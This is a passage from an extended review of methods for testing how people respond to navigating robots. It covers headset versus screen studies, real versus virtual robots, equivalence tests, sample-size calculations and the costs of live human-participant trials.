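A first-person view seems to have mattered mainly when the robot came close. Neither rating differed significantly between the distant pedestrian's first-person view and the overhead view. Someone looking down can see the robot pass within a metre of a pedestrian, but not from that pedestrian's position.

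The nod is a more striking example. For the near pedestrian, it raised the robot's sociability score from 3.50 to 4.48. From above, it changed nothing, so a developer who tested it only with overhead videos would have concluded that it was useless. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't adjust the p-value for that increase (0.023) for the number of comparisons they made. The robot also slowed down as it nodded, which may have felt considerate to someone in its way. The nod didn't make the robot less disturbing, and Agrawal and colleagues advise developers to use such gestures while keeping the robot as far from people as possible.

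Participants who were more anxious about dealing with robots also gave lower sociability ratings, and this anxiety accounted for 39% of the variation between participants. Because everyone saw all nine scenes, the comparison of views doesn't depend on which people saw which view. A study that gives each interface to different people needs many more participants to keep differences between them from skewing the comparison.

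Because all the views appeared in a headset, the study can't show whether a first-person video on a laptop would have worked as well. It also doesn't cover what happens when people can step aside. Guzzi and Giusti let people walk around in a wireless headset among virtual wheelchairs. They report, without giving measurements, that robots generally look slower to passive observers than to people who are avoiding them. If they are right, a developer who uses videos to choose a comfortable speed will tend to choose one that is too fast.

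### The same paths in a headset and on a screen

de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, compared a headset with flat screens directly. They used iGibson to simulate a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, driving past boxes and a person who stood still. Each of 31 participants saw 25 pairs of recorded paths and chose the one they preferred in each pair. They judged the same pairs three times, once with each interface, in random order:

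- in a Vive Pro Eye headset, from the position of the standing person
- in a first-person video, from the same position, with the camera following the robot
- in an overhead video that showed the whole path, with a wooden mannequin in the person's place

That makes 2,325 choices. As in the study of viewpoints, the participants judged the robot without steering an avatar. The headset and the first-person video showed the same viewpoint, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of presence. But the headset also gave a sense of depth and let people look around freely, while the video was only 720 by 404 pixels.

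People preferred the headset. They felt more immersed in it than with either video, more confident in their judgements and less bored. About 81% ranked it first for usefulness and 91% as the interface they intended to use, though no interface stood out as the easiest. The first-person video did worst, and nobody ranked it first for intended use. This suggests that a first-person view isn't an advantage in itself for judging a path. On a flat screen, it lacked both the overview of the overhead video and the depth of the headset.

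Whether the headset changed their choices is harder to tell. These are the shares of pairs for which people made the same choice with two interfaces:

| Interfaces | Same choice |
|---|---|
| Headset and overhead video | 69.2% |
| Headset and first-person video | 68.6% |
| Overhead video and first-person video | 67.0% |

Two random choices would agree 50% of the time. de Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences can change with the interface and that researchers should use the same one throughout a study. The advice is sensible, but inconsistent choices could produce the same figures. Suppose someone picks the path they prefer 81% of the time and the other path 19%, whatever the interface. They will make the same choice twice in 0.81² + 0.19² = 69% of pairs. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to show people some pairs twice in the same interface and measure how often they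 made the same choice.

The three agreement figures are nearly the same, so they also don't point to a particular cause. If viewpoint mattered most, the headset results should have agreed best with those from the first-person video, and if presence mattered most, the results from the two videos should have agreed best with each other.

Better evidence comes from the cases where people chose one path on a screen and the other in the headset. On a screen, they tended to choose shorter, straighter paths, sometimes with the robot closer to the person, while in the headset they accepted more of a detour in return for more space. Inconsistency alone wouldn't produce this pattern unless people were also more careless with one interface than another, which is possible because they felt less confident on a screen. The researchers report these differences without a significance test because they hadn't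 controlled how the two paths in a pair differed.

### What the robots learned from each interface

de Heuvel and colleagues then used the choices to train robots. For each interface, they trained a neural network to predict which path people would prefer. The network's output became part of the reward in reinforcement learning, with a weight of 20%, while the other 80% came from the basic task of reaching the goal quickly without collisions. A fourth robot learned only the basic task. The researchers ran each robot through 1,000 random scenes:

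| Measure | Headset | Overhead video | First-person video | No preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Travel time | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Collision rate | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

The robot trained on choices people made in a headset kept 13 centimetres further from the person than the one trained on overhead videos, and took no longer. This matches the finding that people are more disturbed by a close pass in first person than from above. Both studies suggest that people care less about distance when they watch from above than when they stand in the scene, though both come from the same laboratory in Bonn.

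The 13 centimetres could be partly luck. The paper reports only one robot per interface, and repeating the training can produce a different robot, as it did with Learn-Single in Habitat. Nobody judged the trained robots in the study, either. A useful follow-up would test whether people in a headset prefer the robot trained on headset choices, and whether they can tell the difference.

De Heuvel and colleagues cite two other comparisons, both involving people who operate robots. In a 2024 study by LeMasurier and colleagues, people planned a robot's movements and handling of objects. They performed better with a keyboard and mouse, but had fewer collisions in virtual reality. In a 2023 study by Wozniak and colleagues, people corrected a robot's mistakes about what its sensors detected, and preferred a headset to a screen. Operators need to understand a robot's surroundings and give it precise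 instructions, so these results don't show how someone would feel about sharing a hallway with a robot.

### Choosing an interface for the question

A browser is probably enough when the answer depends on what the robot and the person do and in what order, as it did in the Habitat studies. It also seems adequate for comparing how competent two robots look, provided people can steer. Browser studies can also reach people outside a robotics laboratory more easily. In the four-group study, which recruited three of its groups online, 78 of the 160 participants were 45 or older. The average age was under 28 in both headset studies from Bonn.

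A headset is easier to justify when a study's question depends on where the person's body is, such as how close a robot may pass, how fast it may approach, or whether a gesture reassures the person it is meant for. On a laptop, a robot a metre away is a few centimetres tall, and its size depends on the screen. In a headset it appears life-sized, and the person can look down at it or turn to see whether it is still behind them. This argument rests mostly on how the displays work. The evidence on close passes and nodding comes from comparing different views in the same headset, not from comparing a headset with a screen. A group that can't afford headset sessions could reasonably try first-person scenes in a browser before deciding that it needs them.

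Researchers also need a headset to record natural movement, such as leaning away or turning a shoulder to let the robot by, and people must be free to move while wearing it. People who are carried along a fixed path, as in the study of viewpoints, can report that the robot came too close but can't get out of its way.

For some questions, researchers can avoid the simulated room. The headset that Guzzi and Giusti use can film the person's real surroundings and add virtual robots to the view, so a virtual wheelchair can appear to drive through a real door. This would remove the plain virtual room, which may have made the simulated laboratory more tiring, but it limits the test to rooms that the researchers have.

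Overhead videos are best kept for questions about the path itself, such as whether it is direct or needlessly winding. Even then, researchers shouldn't compare one robot's ratings from overhead videos with another's from a headset. If people rate the robot they saw in the headset as less sociable, they may only be reacting to having it pass a metre away.

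## Do people treat a virtual robot as they treat a real one?

A headset may give people a better sense than a screen of what it's like to stand near a robot, but it could still mislead them. To check, researchers have to stage the same encounter with a physical robot and a virtual copy. These studies suggest that people usually react to both in similar ways, so a robot that passes too close for comfort in a factory also does so in a headset. The strength of their reactions matches less closely. People often want more space from the virtual robot and feel less safe around it.

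The paired study closest to social navigation is *Validating Virtual Reality for Studying Multimodal Human-Robot Interaction* (Arunachalam, Singamaneni and Alami, July 2026). Each of its 21 participants met a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, in a real arena with motion-capture cameras and in an immersive virtual copy of it. In one scenario the person's path crossed the robot's at a right angle, and in the other they passed each other. Participants rated how socially aware the robot seemed and how comfortable they felt, while the researchers recorded their paths and where their heads pointed. The ratings were similar in both settings, and people moved around the virtual robot in ways consistent with how they moved around the real one.

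This is better evidence than the campus test of the SEAN headset ratings, in which one group wore the headset and another met the physical robot. But crossing and passing are among the simplest things a person and a robot can do together, and neither requires touching the robot or taking anything from it.

### Why a virtual robot might feel different

The most obvious reason people might treat a virtual robot differently is that it can't hurt them. They might stand closer to it or move away later than they would in a real hallway. But knowing they're safe doesn't always remove the fear. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) sent a large automated vehicle past ten factory workers, both in real life and in a virtual reality headset. Three of them felt less safe in virtual reality, even though they knew the virtual vehicle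 couldn't hurt them.

The virtual robot also has no solid body. In *Virtual reality check*, Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023) built a virtual art gallery where the guide robot and the visitor could pass through each other. Nobody did, but the researchers think that knowing it was possible may have affected how far from the robot people stood.

Noise from a real robot can affect how people respond to a virtual one. For *Toward Virtual Reality-based Evaluation of Robot Navigation among People*, Grzeskowiak and colleagues put a person in one half of a room and a real Pepper, a humanoid on a wheeled base, in the other. Both appeared face to face in a shared virtual room. Some participants could hear the real robot's motors through the headset and used the noise to time their steps, so they were partly responding to the robot across the real room.

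People tend to see objects in a headset as closer than they are. The headset that Grzeskowiak and colleagues used also showed at most 100 degrees of the scene, about half of what people see without one, so a robot coming from the side appears late unless the wearer turns to look. This narrow view could change how people move their heads when a robot crosses their path, even if they feel the same about a virtual robot as a real one.

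The avatar can also distract people. Some of the same participants disliked having a virtual body that didn't fit their own. In another study, the researchers set each avatar to its user's measured walking speed, but several people still complained that it was far too slow.

The lack of danger should bring people closer to the virtual robot, while the error in judging distance should keep them further away. If these two effects cancelled out, the average distance would match the distance people keep from a real robot, even though they had perceived the encounter quite differently.

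Participants also know they are in a study, whether the robot is virtual or real. Someone who meets a real robot in a laboratory trusts the researchers to stop it before it hits them. So even if people behaved identically in the headset and in the laboratory, that wouldn't show how they behave around a robot in their own kitchens.

### How close people stand

Grzeskowiak and colleagues asked people to stay 1.5 metres from Pepper while the robot rolled slowly forwards and backwards in front of them. Nobody had to avoid the robot or walk past it. On average, people kept 1.39 metres from the real robot and 1.03 metres from the virtual one, which they saw in a headset. The researchers suggest that people were more afraid of colliding with the real robot than with the virtual one.

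Those 36 centimetres may have other explanations. Tracking problems left usable data from only five of the seven participants. The two settings also used different tracking systems, and in the virtual condition the robot's position came from its own motion sensors, which drifted and overestimated its speed. When the robot had to keep its distance from the person instead, the average distances were almost identical, at 1.73 and 1.74 metres, but those mostly reflect the robot's controller.

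Other studies have found the opposite. Rui Li, van Almkerk and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics between Virtual Reality and the Real World*, found that people preferred to be closer to a physical robot than to a virtual one, and that the virtual robot made them more uncomfortable. The robot was again a Pepper, according to Li's 2018 thesis of the same title. Changing how familiar the virtual room looked had little effect, so a more faithful copy of the laboratory probably wouldn't have removed the difference. A later paper on robot gestures, discussed below, misreports this result, stating that people wanted more space from the physical robot.

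*Assessing Perceived Discomfort and Proxemic Behavior* used augmented reality, which adds a virtual robot to a view of the real room. A humanoid service robot approached 32 people, once as a physical machine, once as a virtual copy of the same size, and twice as a smaller virtual copy. People wanted more distance from the virtual robot than from the real one, but didn't report more discomfort. An artificial room can't have been the cause, because they were in a real room throughout. The display or the robot's appearance is a more likely cause.

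Plomin and colleagues repeatedly measured how far people stayed from a robot. Their 30 participants, aged 19 to 78, toured a small gallery with Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen and no arms. Ten people followed the real robot, ten wore a headset, and ten sat at a large screen with a gamepad. The table shows how many centimetres further from the robot the headset and screen groups stayed than the group with the real one. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

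| Where | Headset | Range | Screen and gamepad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the first painting | 24 further | 1 closer to 48 further | 124 further |
| First painting | 11 further | 5 closer to 28 further | 87 further |
| Second painting | 8 closer | 27 closer to 12 further | 50 further |
| Third painting | 6 further | 9 closer to 21 further | 30 further |
| Fourth painting | 5 further | 12 closer to 22 further | 28 further |
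| Fifth painting | 1 further | 22 closer to 24 further | 12 further |

On the first walk, people stayed an average of 0.74 metres from the real robot, 0.98 metres from the one in the headset and 1.98 metres from the one on the screen. By the fifth painting, the groups kept similar distances. Measuring only the first walk would have led a researcher to report, as Li's team did, that people stay farther from virtual robots than from real ones.

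The gap on the screen seems to have had little to do with trust in the robot. Six of the ten people had never used a gamepad, and they averaged 2.24 metres on that walk, compared with 1.58 metres for the other four. Two participants said they stood back to see the robot and the painting together. A developer could easily have mistaken either of these for wariness.

The convergence is also a bit less impressive than it looks, because each painting probably has a best viewing spot, and visitors may have headed there wherever the robot was. Plomin and colleagues suggest measuring where people stand without a robot, which would settle this.

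### A truck passes at three distances

Developers may want to know how many metres of clearance a robot should give people. This requires *absolute agreement*, meaning that the virtual encounter gives the same values as the real one. If they only want to know which of two routes people will like better, *relative agreement* is enough, meaning that the routes come out in the same order in the virtual and real encounters.

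Howey and colleagues provide the clearest example of how people's responses to real and virtual robots can differ. Their participants worked in assembly and logistics at a forklift manufacturer in Hamburg. Each stood still while a real order picker, a large warehouse vehicle converted to drive itself, approached at up to 1.6 metres a second, slowed to 0.8, flashed an amber light and steered around them. It followed one of three routes, which the researchers called aggressive, medium and calm. The aggressive route left the smallest permissible gap, and the calm one left plenty of room. The headset version used the same routes and signals and added realistic driving sounds.

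In both settings, people squeezed a controller's trigger harder the more threatened they felt. The last two columns show the pressure summed along the vehicle's path.

| Route | Trigger used, real | Trigger used, headset | Seconds held, real | Seconds held, headset | Total threat, real | Total threat, headset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 75% of trials | 90% of trials | 3.8 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
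| Medium | 50% | 40% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Calm | 20% | 30% | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The aggressive route was the most threatening on every measure, both in the headset and with the real vehicle, so a developer could have learned from a headset test that it was a bad idea. But the values differed between the two settings, and people held the trigger for about two-thirds longer in the headset.

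The order of the other two routes is less certain. With the real vehicle, the calm route did at least as well as the medium one on all three measures. In the headset, people held the trigger longer on the calm route than on the medium one, and their total threat was higher. This reversal could be chance, since there were only ten people and they differed greatly from one another, and the researchers didn't test it. But it suggests that headset and real-vehicle rankings are more likely to disagree about two acceptable routes than about a frightening route and an acceptable one. This matters for developers who have already fixed the obvious faults, because they will mostly be comparing acceptable routes.

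Participants also rated each pass on a five-point scale from "much too unsafe" to "much safer than necessary". Averaged over the three routes, the headset ratings were 0.7 points lower. A developer can't correct for this by adding 0.7, because the gap varied. The medium route's typical rating was about the same in both settings, while the calm route's was 4 with the real vehicle and 3 in the headset. A 3 presumably means about right. If so, workers who met the real vehicle thought the calm route wasted space, and those in the headset didn't.

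Howey and colleagues then let the participants design their own routes, in the headset only. People chose roughly the medium route's sideways distance and the calm route's early turn, with a reported preferred clearance of 1.5 to 2 metres. The same people reported that the virtual vehicle seemed closer and faster than the real one, so they may have asked for more room than they would want on the factory floor. Too much clearance is at least a safe error, but in a narrow hallway at home, a robot that leaves an extra half-metre may have to stop every time it meets someone.

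### A ball that rolls towards you

In *Virtual-reality as a Simulation Tool for Non-humanoid Social Robots* (2020), Sadka, Zuckerman and colleagues tested relative agreement using a robot with no face or limbs, just a small ball on a dome. The ball can roll into view towards a person, which people tend to read as a greeting, or roll away out of sight behind the dome, which they tend to read as avoidance. Thirty-eight students walked into a room, turned to face the robot, watched one of these gestures and rated what they saw. Some did this in a real room, while others wore a headset and walked through a virtual copy of it, with a real partition standing where the virtual one appeared.

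Both groups told the gestures apart very clearly. Whether the robot was real or virtual made no significant difference to any rating. Relative agreement depends on whether the gap between the two gestures was larger in one setting than in the other, and the researchers found no significant difference there either.

Sadka and colleagues also calculated *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. Here a value above 1 favours the explanation that the setting changed how people read the gestures, and a value below 1 favours no change. The four values were 0.27, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.69, so all favour no change, but some only barely. At 0.69, the data are just 1.4 times as likely if the setting made no difference as if it did. The researchers treat 3 as the point at which evidence for a change becomes compelling. The equivalent threshold for evidence against a change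 is one third or less, and only the 0.27, for negative encounters such as being ignored, meets it.

The gestures were also an easy case, because the researchers chose ones that an earlier study had shown people read in opposite ways. It is much harder to guess from this whether a headset preserves a subtler difference, such as that between a friendly approach and a slightly hesitant one.

### The same score by a different route

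People can do equally well with a real and a virtual robot and still approach the task differently. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) had 28 people guard computer servers in two university buildings. Half walked around the real buildings, and half steered an avatar through an on-screen copy, without a headset. In both versions, small wheeled robots patrolled the server rooms and sent alerts when someone pretending to be a hacker came in. Participants had to get there in time to interrupt the hacker. They also had to keep the servers from overheating.

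Neither performance nor trust in the robots differed significantly between people in the real buildings and people at a screen. But by their own accounts, those in the real buildings mostly stayed in a monitoring room, watched the robots' video and went out when they had to, while those at a screen tended to patrol. The interviews also suggest that the two groups saw the robots differently. People in the real buildings called them things like "glorified security cameras", while people at a screen were more likely to speak of assistants or teammates. The researchers who sorted these comments knew which group each person was in, which may have made the difference look larger.

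The most likely reason for the patrolling is that virtual walking, unlike real walking, isn't tiring. In the last of three trials, people in the real buildings reported much higher physical demand than people at a screen, who reported higher mental demand. Keyboard users in Tsoi and colleagues' study also found a simulated meeting more mentally demanding than a real one.

This could matter for the household studies in Habitat, where participants could cross a home by holding down a key and moved more than half the objects themselves. People who had to walk and climb stairs to do the same work might leave considerably more of it to the robot, and might mind a slow robot less.

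Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024), in *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, designed their study to remove this kind of difference. Their 29 participants worked with a robot arm to assemble small structures, either at a workbench or in a browser with a mouse. A pilot study had shown that dragging a part with a mouse is faster than picking it up, so mouse users would have done more of the work. The researchers added a traffic light to both versions and let people take a new part only when it was green. They adjusted the wait so that the person's speed relative to the robot's was the same in both.

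They then compared the order in which people placed the parts. Every strategy that appeared at the workbench also appeared in the browser. When building three identical towers, 26 of the 29 people worked layer by layer. When building a structure with a front and a rear part, people used the same strategies in both settings, but perhaps not equally often. About half the people at the workbench finished the front first, compared with about a quarter of those in the browser, who more often switched between front and rear. Hümmer and colleagues attribute this difference to chance and the small sample, which is plausible. But they plan to use browser data to build automated avatars for testing robots, so how often people use each strategy also matters. A robot tested mostly with partners who switch back and forth may be poorly prepared for people who finish one part before starting the other.

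### Why "no significant difference" can mean very little

Most of these studies tested for a difference in how people treat virtual and real robots and didn't find one. When a study has few participants, that is weak evidence that people treat the two the same, because small studies usually miss a real difference.

In a study by Plomin and colleagues, trust in the robot averaged 84 out of 100 with the real robot and 79 in the headset, and the differences among the three groups weren't significant. This is weak evidence because the test's *statistical power* was only 15.5%. If the true differences were as large as those observed, a study of this size would detect them only about once in six or seven attempts. For engagement, the power was 27.1%. The researchers acknowledge the problem and call for larger studies.

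To make it harder to claim that the real robot and the headset are alike, they also counted any p-value below 0.20 as a difference, instead of the usual 0.05. At the paintings, no difference in distance had a p-value that low. On the first walk, the 24-centimetre difference had a p-value of 0.057, so by the researchers' own rule the headset changed people's behaviour there, although their discussion treats the two settings as very similar.

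Dallas and colleagues gave a questionnaire on presence to people who walked through real buildings and to people who looked at a picture of them on a screen. Surprisingly, the two groups' scores didn't differ significantly. It is more likely that 14 people per group were too few, or that the questionnaire doesn't work well for comparing a real place with a virtual one, than that a screen is as good as being there.

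To show that two settings are alike, researchers need an *equivalence test*, which reverses the burden of proof. The standard version, called two one-sided tests, works like this for the distance people keep from a robot:

1. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter.
2. They test whether the data rule out people standing further from the virtual robot by more than the margin.
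3. They test whether the data rule out people standing closer to it by more than the margin.
4. They claim equivalence only if the data rule out both.

Plomin and colleagues' numbers for the fifth painting show how much depends on the margin. The average difference was 1 centimetre, but the confidence interval runs from 22 centimetres closer to 24 centimetres further. With a margin of 25 centimetres, the headset and the real gallery count as equivalent. With a margin of 10 centimetres they don't, because the data leave room for larger differences in both directions. (An equivalence test uses a slightly narrower 90% interval, but that wouldn't fit within 10 centimetres either.)

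The right margin depends on what the developer wants to decide. The robot that de Heuvel and colleagues trained on headset choices kept 13 centimetres further from people than the one trained on overhead videos. Studying effects of that size requires a margin below 13 centimetres, so a headset that could be off by 20 would not be accurate enough. A margin of 25 centimetres may be good enough for checking whether people let a robot come within arm's reach at all.

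Small margins need a lot of people. For two separate groups, a standard approximation for the number in each group is

n ≈ 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × (s / m)²

where s is the standard deviation of individual distances and m is the margin. The two constants give a 5% risk of wrongly claiming equivalence and an 80% chance of confirming it when the true difference is zero. On the first walk in the gallery, s was about 0.22 metres. A margin of 10 centimetres would therefore take roughly 80 people in each group, eight times as many as Plomin and colleagues had. Halving the margin would quadruple the number.

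Having the same people meet both robots, as Arunachalam and colleagues did, usually helps because the test then depends only on how much each person's behaviour changes between settings. Even so, an equivalence test with 21 people would have an 80% chance of success only if the margin was at least about two-thirds of the standard deviation of those changes. Relative agreement also needs a margin for how much the gap between two robot behaviours may shrink or grow.

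For questionnaires, it's hard to choose a reasonable margin. Hümmer and colleagues wanted to use an equivalence test but had no sound basis for deciding how large a difference in perceived safety or workload would matter. They looked for ordinary differences instead and found no significant ones, though answers about whether the robot's movements were uncomfortable differed almost significantly (p = 0.07). They considered 29 people enough because that is typical of laboratory studies of people working with robots, but a typical sample may still be too small.

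Researchers could choose a margin for ratings based on the decision the ratings will inform. If developers would reject a robot whose comfort score fell by a full point, a headset that shifts scores by less than a quarter of a point would rarely change their decision, but a shift of 0.7 points often would.

### Household encounters that these studies leave out

These comparisons took place in an arena, a gallery, a factory, laboratories and university buildings, but none took place in a home. Most participants were students or working-age adults. Plomin and colleagues included people up to age 78, but with ten people per group they couldn't examine older people separately. Sadka and colleagues cite an earlier study in which children had a similar social experience with a real storytelling humanoid called Arash and a virtual version of it. Children who enjoy the same story from both may still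 treat them very differently when they can climb on the real robot.

None of these studies tested what happens when a robot bumps into a person, although visitors to Plomin and colleagues' gallery did use the robot's touchscreen with a real or virtual hand. A home robot might brush against someone's leg or back into them at the sink. A headset can show the collision and a controller can vibrate, but neither can push the person off balance, and how people recover from a push is much of what a developer would want to know.

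No one in these studies took a hot or sharp object from the robot. During a handover, people judge partly by weight and grip whether the other side has let go. A virtual mug of tea has no weight to feel and nothing to spill, so the person taking it has little reason to wait until the grip is secure. They may grab a virtual knife by the blade without noticing. A fast, smooth handover in a headset could therefore come from carelessness that would cause an injury in a real kitchen. Researchers could safely compare virtual and real handovers by using a lukewarm mug and a blunt knife in the real ones, though this would also remove some of the fear.

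Startle reactions are difficult to compare for a different reason. Someone who has been surprised by a robot coming around a corner in one setting will expect it in the other. Researchers would have to put different people in each setting, which would again require large samples, and each person would supply only one useful measurement.

No one lived with the robot, either. Dallas and colleagues' participants worked with theirs for 45 minutes, not counting pauses, and a visit to Plomin and colleagues' gallery covered five paintings. Distances in the gallery changed even during that short tour. After several weeks, people may stop noticing a robot that made them nervous at first, or lose patience with one that seemed charming. Researchers could measure how reactions change over the first few weeks with a real robot, but people won't wear a headset at home for that long, partly because of cybersickness.

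## How many trials can live participants supply?

Habitat's live study supplied 600 episodes with a robot, as many as software could run in minutes. Those 600 episodes were enough to show that the robots saved people a lot of time, but too few to show that a robot rarely hurts anyone. Browser studies help by reaching more people. Other methods, such as replaying recordings or programming avatars to react, produce more episodes without adding people, so their results are only as reliable as the recordings and assumptions behind them.

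### Eight minutes or five and a half hours

In Puig and colleagues' study, 30 people did ten episodes with each of two robots. Going by the estimated averages, those 600 episodes took about

300 × 936.6 + 300 × 1,015.05 ≈ 585,000 steps.

At 30 steps a second, 585,000 steps take nearly five and a half hours of play. Habitat's benchmark rate is 1,191 steps a second on one graphics card, so automated simulation would run the same number in about eight minutes (585,000 / 1,191 ≈ 491 seconds).

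Eight minutes is optimistic because the robot and the avatar took random actions in the benchmark, so the computer spent no time running their policies. A benchmark step may also cover a different amount of simulated time from a step in the live study. The team's training runs give a more realistic rate. The robot took about 300 million steps to learn to drive to an object without hitting an avatar that walked around at random. This took six days on four newer graphics cards, or about 580 steps a second. At that rate, 585,000 steps would take 17 minutes.

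The gap matters more for training than for testing. Live participants would need almost four months of uninterrupted play to supply the 300 million steps used to train one skill. Robots in Habitat therefore learn with automated avatars, and people take part only when a finished policy is ready to test.

Each participant played for only about 18 minutes, including the ten episodes they played alone. Much of the cost of a live study comes from finding people, training them and running the sessions.

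### What a rating costs

The 60 people who followed the robot for *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* received $15 each for 45 minutes to an hour. The total of $900 covered 2,969 pauses, or about 30 cents a pause. Participants answered three questions at each pause, so each answer cost about 10 cents.

Having other people guess the ratings was no cheaper. The 100 online observers each received $7.50 for about half an hour, plus 12.5 cents for every correct guess. Ten observers assessed each of the three versions of 120 samples, for a total of 3,600 assessments. Given how often they were right, each assessment must have cost about 33 cents, slightly more than a rating from the participant.

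These figures leave out staff and equipment. If an employee paid $30 an hour spent an hour on each of the 60 headset sessions, wages would add $1,800, twice what the participants received. Only one person can use a headset at a time, so 60 sessions on one headset, at six a day, would take two working weeks.

Many people can take part in a browser study at once, without an appointment or a member of staff. Browser studies don't save much on pay, though. Tsoi and colleagues paid their online participants $5 for an expected 20 minutes, the same hourly rate as their laboratory participants.

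They also lost a quarter of the people they recruited. Of 213 participants, they excluded 53:

- 35 had incomplete recordings or surveys
- 14 had other technical problems or didn't follow the instructions
- 4 had already taken part in another group

All 35 came from the two groups that met the robot or steered an avatar. Those groups ended up with 80 usable participants, so at least 30% of the people in them supplied no usable data. Fewer things could go wrong in the viewers' groups.

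The team that collected the headset ratings also tried a browser version, with webcams to film people's faces. It chose the headset because it thought immersion was important for natural reactions. In-person sessions also avoided slow connections and distractions at home.

Neither method reaches everyone a household robot would meet. The headset participants were mostly students, and none was older than 43. Tsoi and colleagues' online participants needed a computer with a physical keyboard, and only 2 of the 160 people in the final sample were 75 or older. Developers of a robot for older people would have to recruit them deliberately and probably allow more time for each session.

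### What 300 episodes can't show

In Habitat's live study, the robots collided with people in 12% of episodes under one policy and 13% under the other. A standard approximation for the number of independent episodes needed to tell two such rates apart is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the collision rates and n is the number of episodes for each robot. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. The table applies the formula to several pairs of rates, assuming that each person does ten episodes with each robot and that episodes are as long as Habitat's.

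| Collision rates | Episodes per robot | People | Total hours of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% and 13% | 17,000 | 1,700 | 310 |
| 12% and 15% | 2,000 | 200 | 37 |
| 12% and 20% | 330 | 33 | 6 |
| 12% and 25% | 140 | 14 | 2.5 |

With 300 episodes per robot, Puig and colleagues could have expected to distinguish a rate of 12% from one of about 20%, but not to detect a much smaller difference. A developer may not care about a single percentage point, but the study's 95% confidence intervals run from 8% to 19% for one robot and from 8% to 20% for the other, so it doesn't show that the two are equally safe.

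The rates of serious events are even harder to estimate, because a study may not contain any. Suppose a robot never knocks anyone over in 300 independent encounters. Researchers can find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with this result by solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01. A robot that knocks someone over in 1% of encounters would have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 300 without an incident. In a home where the robot meets someone ten times a day, that rate would mean a fall every ten days on average.

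To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the robot would need about 30,000 episodes without an incident. Software could run them overnight with automated avatars, but the result would show how often the robot knocks over those avatars, not ones controlled by people.

Researchers who use physical robots have the same problem. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) tested eight navigation methods on a wheeled robot with 30 volunteers in a motion-capture laboratory. They ran each method five times in each of eight scenarios, such as passing in a corridor or crossing a room, for 320 runs in total. Only 7 runs ended in a collision with a person, fewer than one per method. The most reliable method reached its goal in all 40 of its runs, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that five runs per combination give limited statistical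 power and describe most differences between methods as tendencies.

### Ten episodes from one person

The calculations above assume that episodes are independent, which they aren't when one person does ten of them. Someone who never gets used to the controls may bump into the robot repeatedly, while someone who is wary of robots may never come near it. After a few episodes, the researchers can largely predict the rest, so they learn less from the later ones.

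The usual correction is

effective episodes = total episodes / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of episodes per person and ρ measures how alike one person's episodes are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). With 30 people doing ten episodes each, ρ = 0 leaves all 300 episodes and ρ = 1 leaves 30, one per person.

Puig and colleagues' statistical model already allows for this, and their confidence intervals show roughly how much information was lost to repetition. If the 300 episodes had been independent, the interval around 12% would have run from about 9% to 16%. The reported interval of 8% to 19% is about what 150 independent episodes would give, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.11. This figure includes the effect of the home as well as the person, because each person played in only one home. If serious events cluster to the same extent, a study of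 this size that recorded none would rule out only rates above 2%.

Longer sessions don't help much. With a ρ of 0.11, ten episodes from one person are worth about five independent ones, fifty are worth about eight, and no number is worth more than about nine. Long sessions also tire people, which may change how they behave. A researcher who can run 300 more episodes would therefore learn more from 30 new people doing ten each than from the first 30 doing ten more each.

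The loss is smaller when researchers compare two robots and every participant meets both, as in Habitat's study. A person who is clumsy with the keyboard probably bumps into both robots, so their clumsiness largely cancels out in the comparison. It still affects an estimate of how often one robot will hit people in general.

### Replaying the same people

Developers can record a live session and reuse it with little extra effort. They can record someone crossing a hallway, then run a new robot through the same hallway a thousand times while the avatar repeats the recorded steps, whatever the robot does. Trepella and colleagues note that *SocNavBench*, a simulator built on pre-collected trajectories, doesn't fully support human reactions to the robot for this reason.

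Because a recorded person can't react to a new robot, a replay can make that robot look worse or better than it is. If the person walked straight ahead because the original robot had stopped for them, a new robot that edges forward might collide with the avatar, although a real person would have slowed down. If the person swerved to avoid the original robot, the avatar will swerve in the replay even when the new robot is nowhere near, which gives the new robot a clear path regardless of how it behaves.

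Developers could keep only the reliable part of a replay by setting a limit in advance, such as half a metre between the old and new robots' positions, and discarding everything after the robots first exceed it. This would leave little of a long shared task, but it might preserve enough of a brief encounter to show whether the robot starts to slow down earlier under a new policy.

Recordings are also useful for tests that don't require people to react to the robot. Developers can test whether a robot's software detects a person behind a table, or how accurately it predicts where someone will walk in the next two seconds. Trepella and colleagues mention two data sets, *THÖR* and *THÖR-MAGNI*, which contain precise indoor recordings of people around mobile robots. They point out that these data sets are suitable for analysing and predicting human movement, but not for comparing robots that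 respond to people in real time.

If 30 adults and no children supplied the recordings, even a thousand replays can only show how the robot copes with those 30 adults' paths.

### Learning an avatar from recordings

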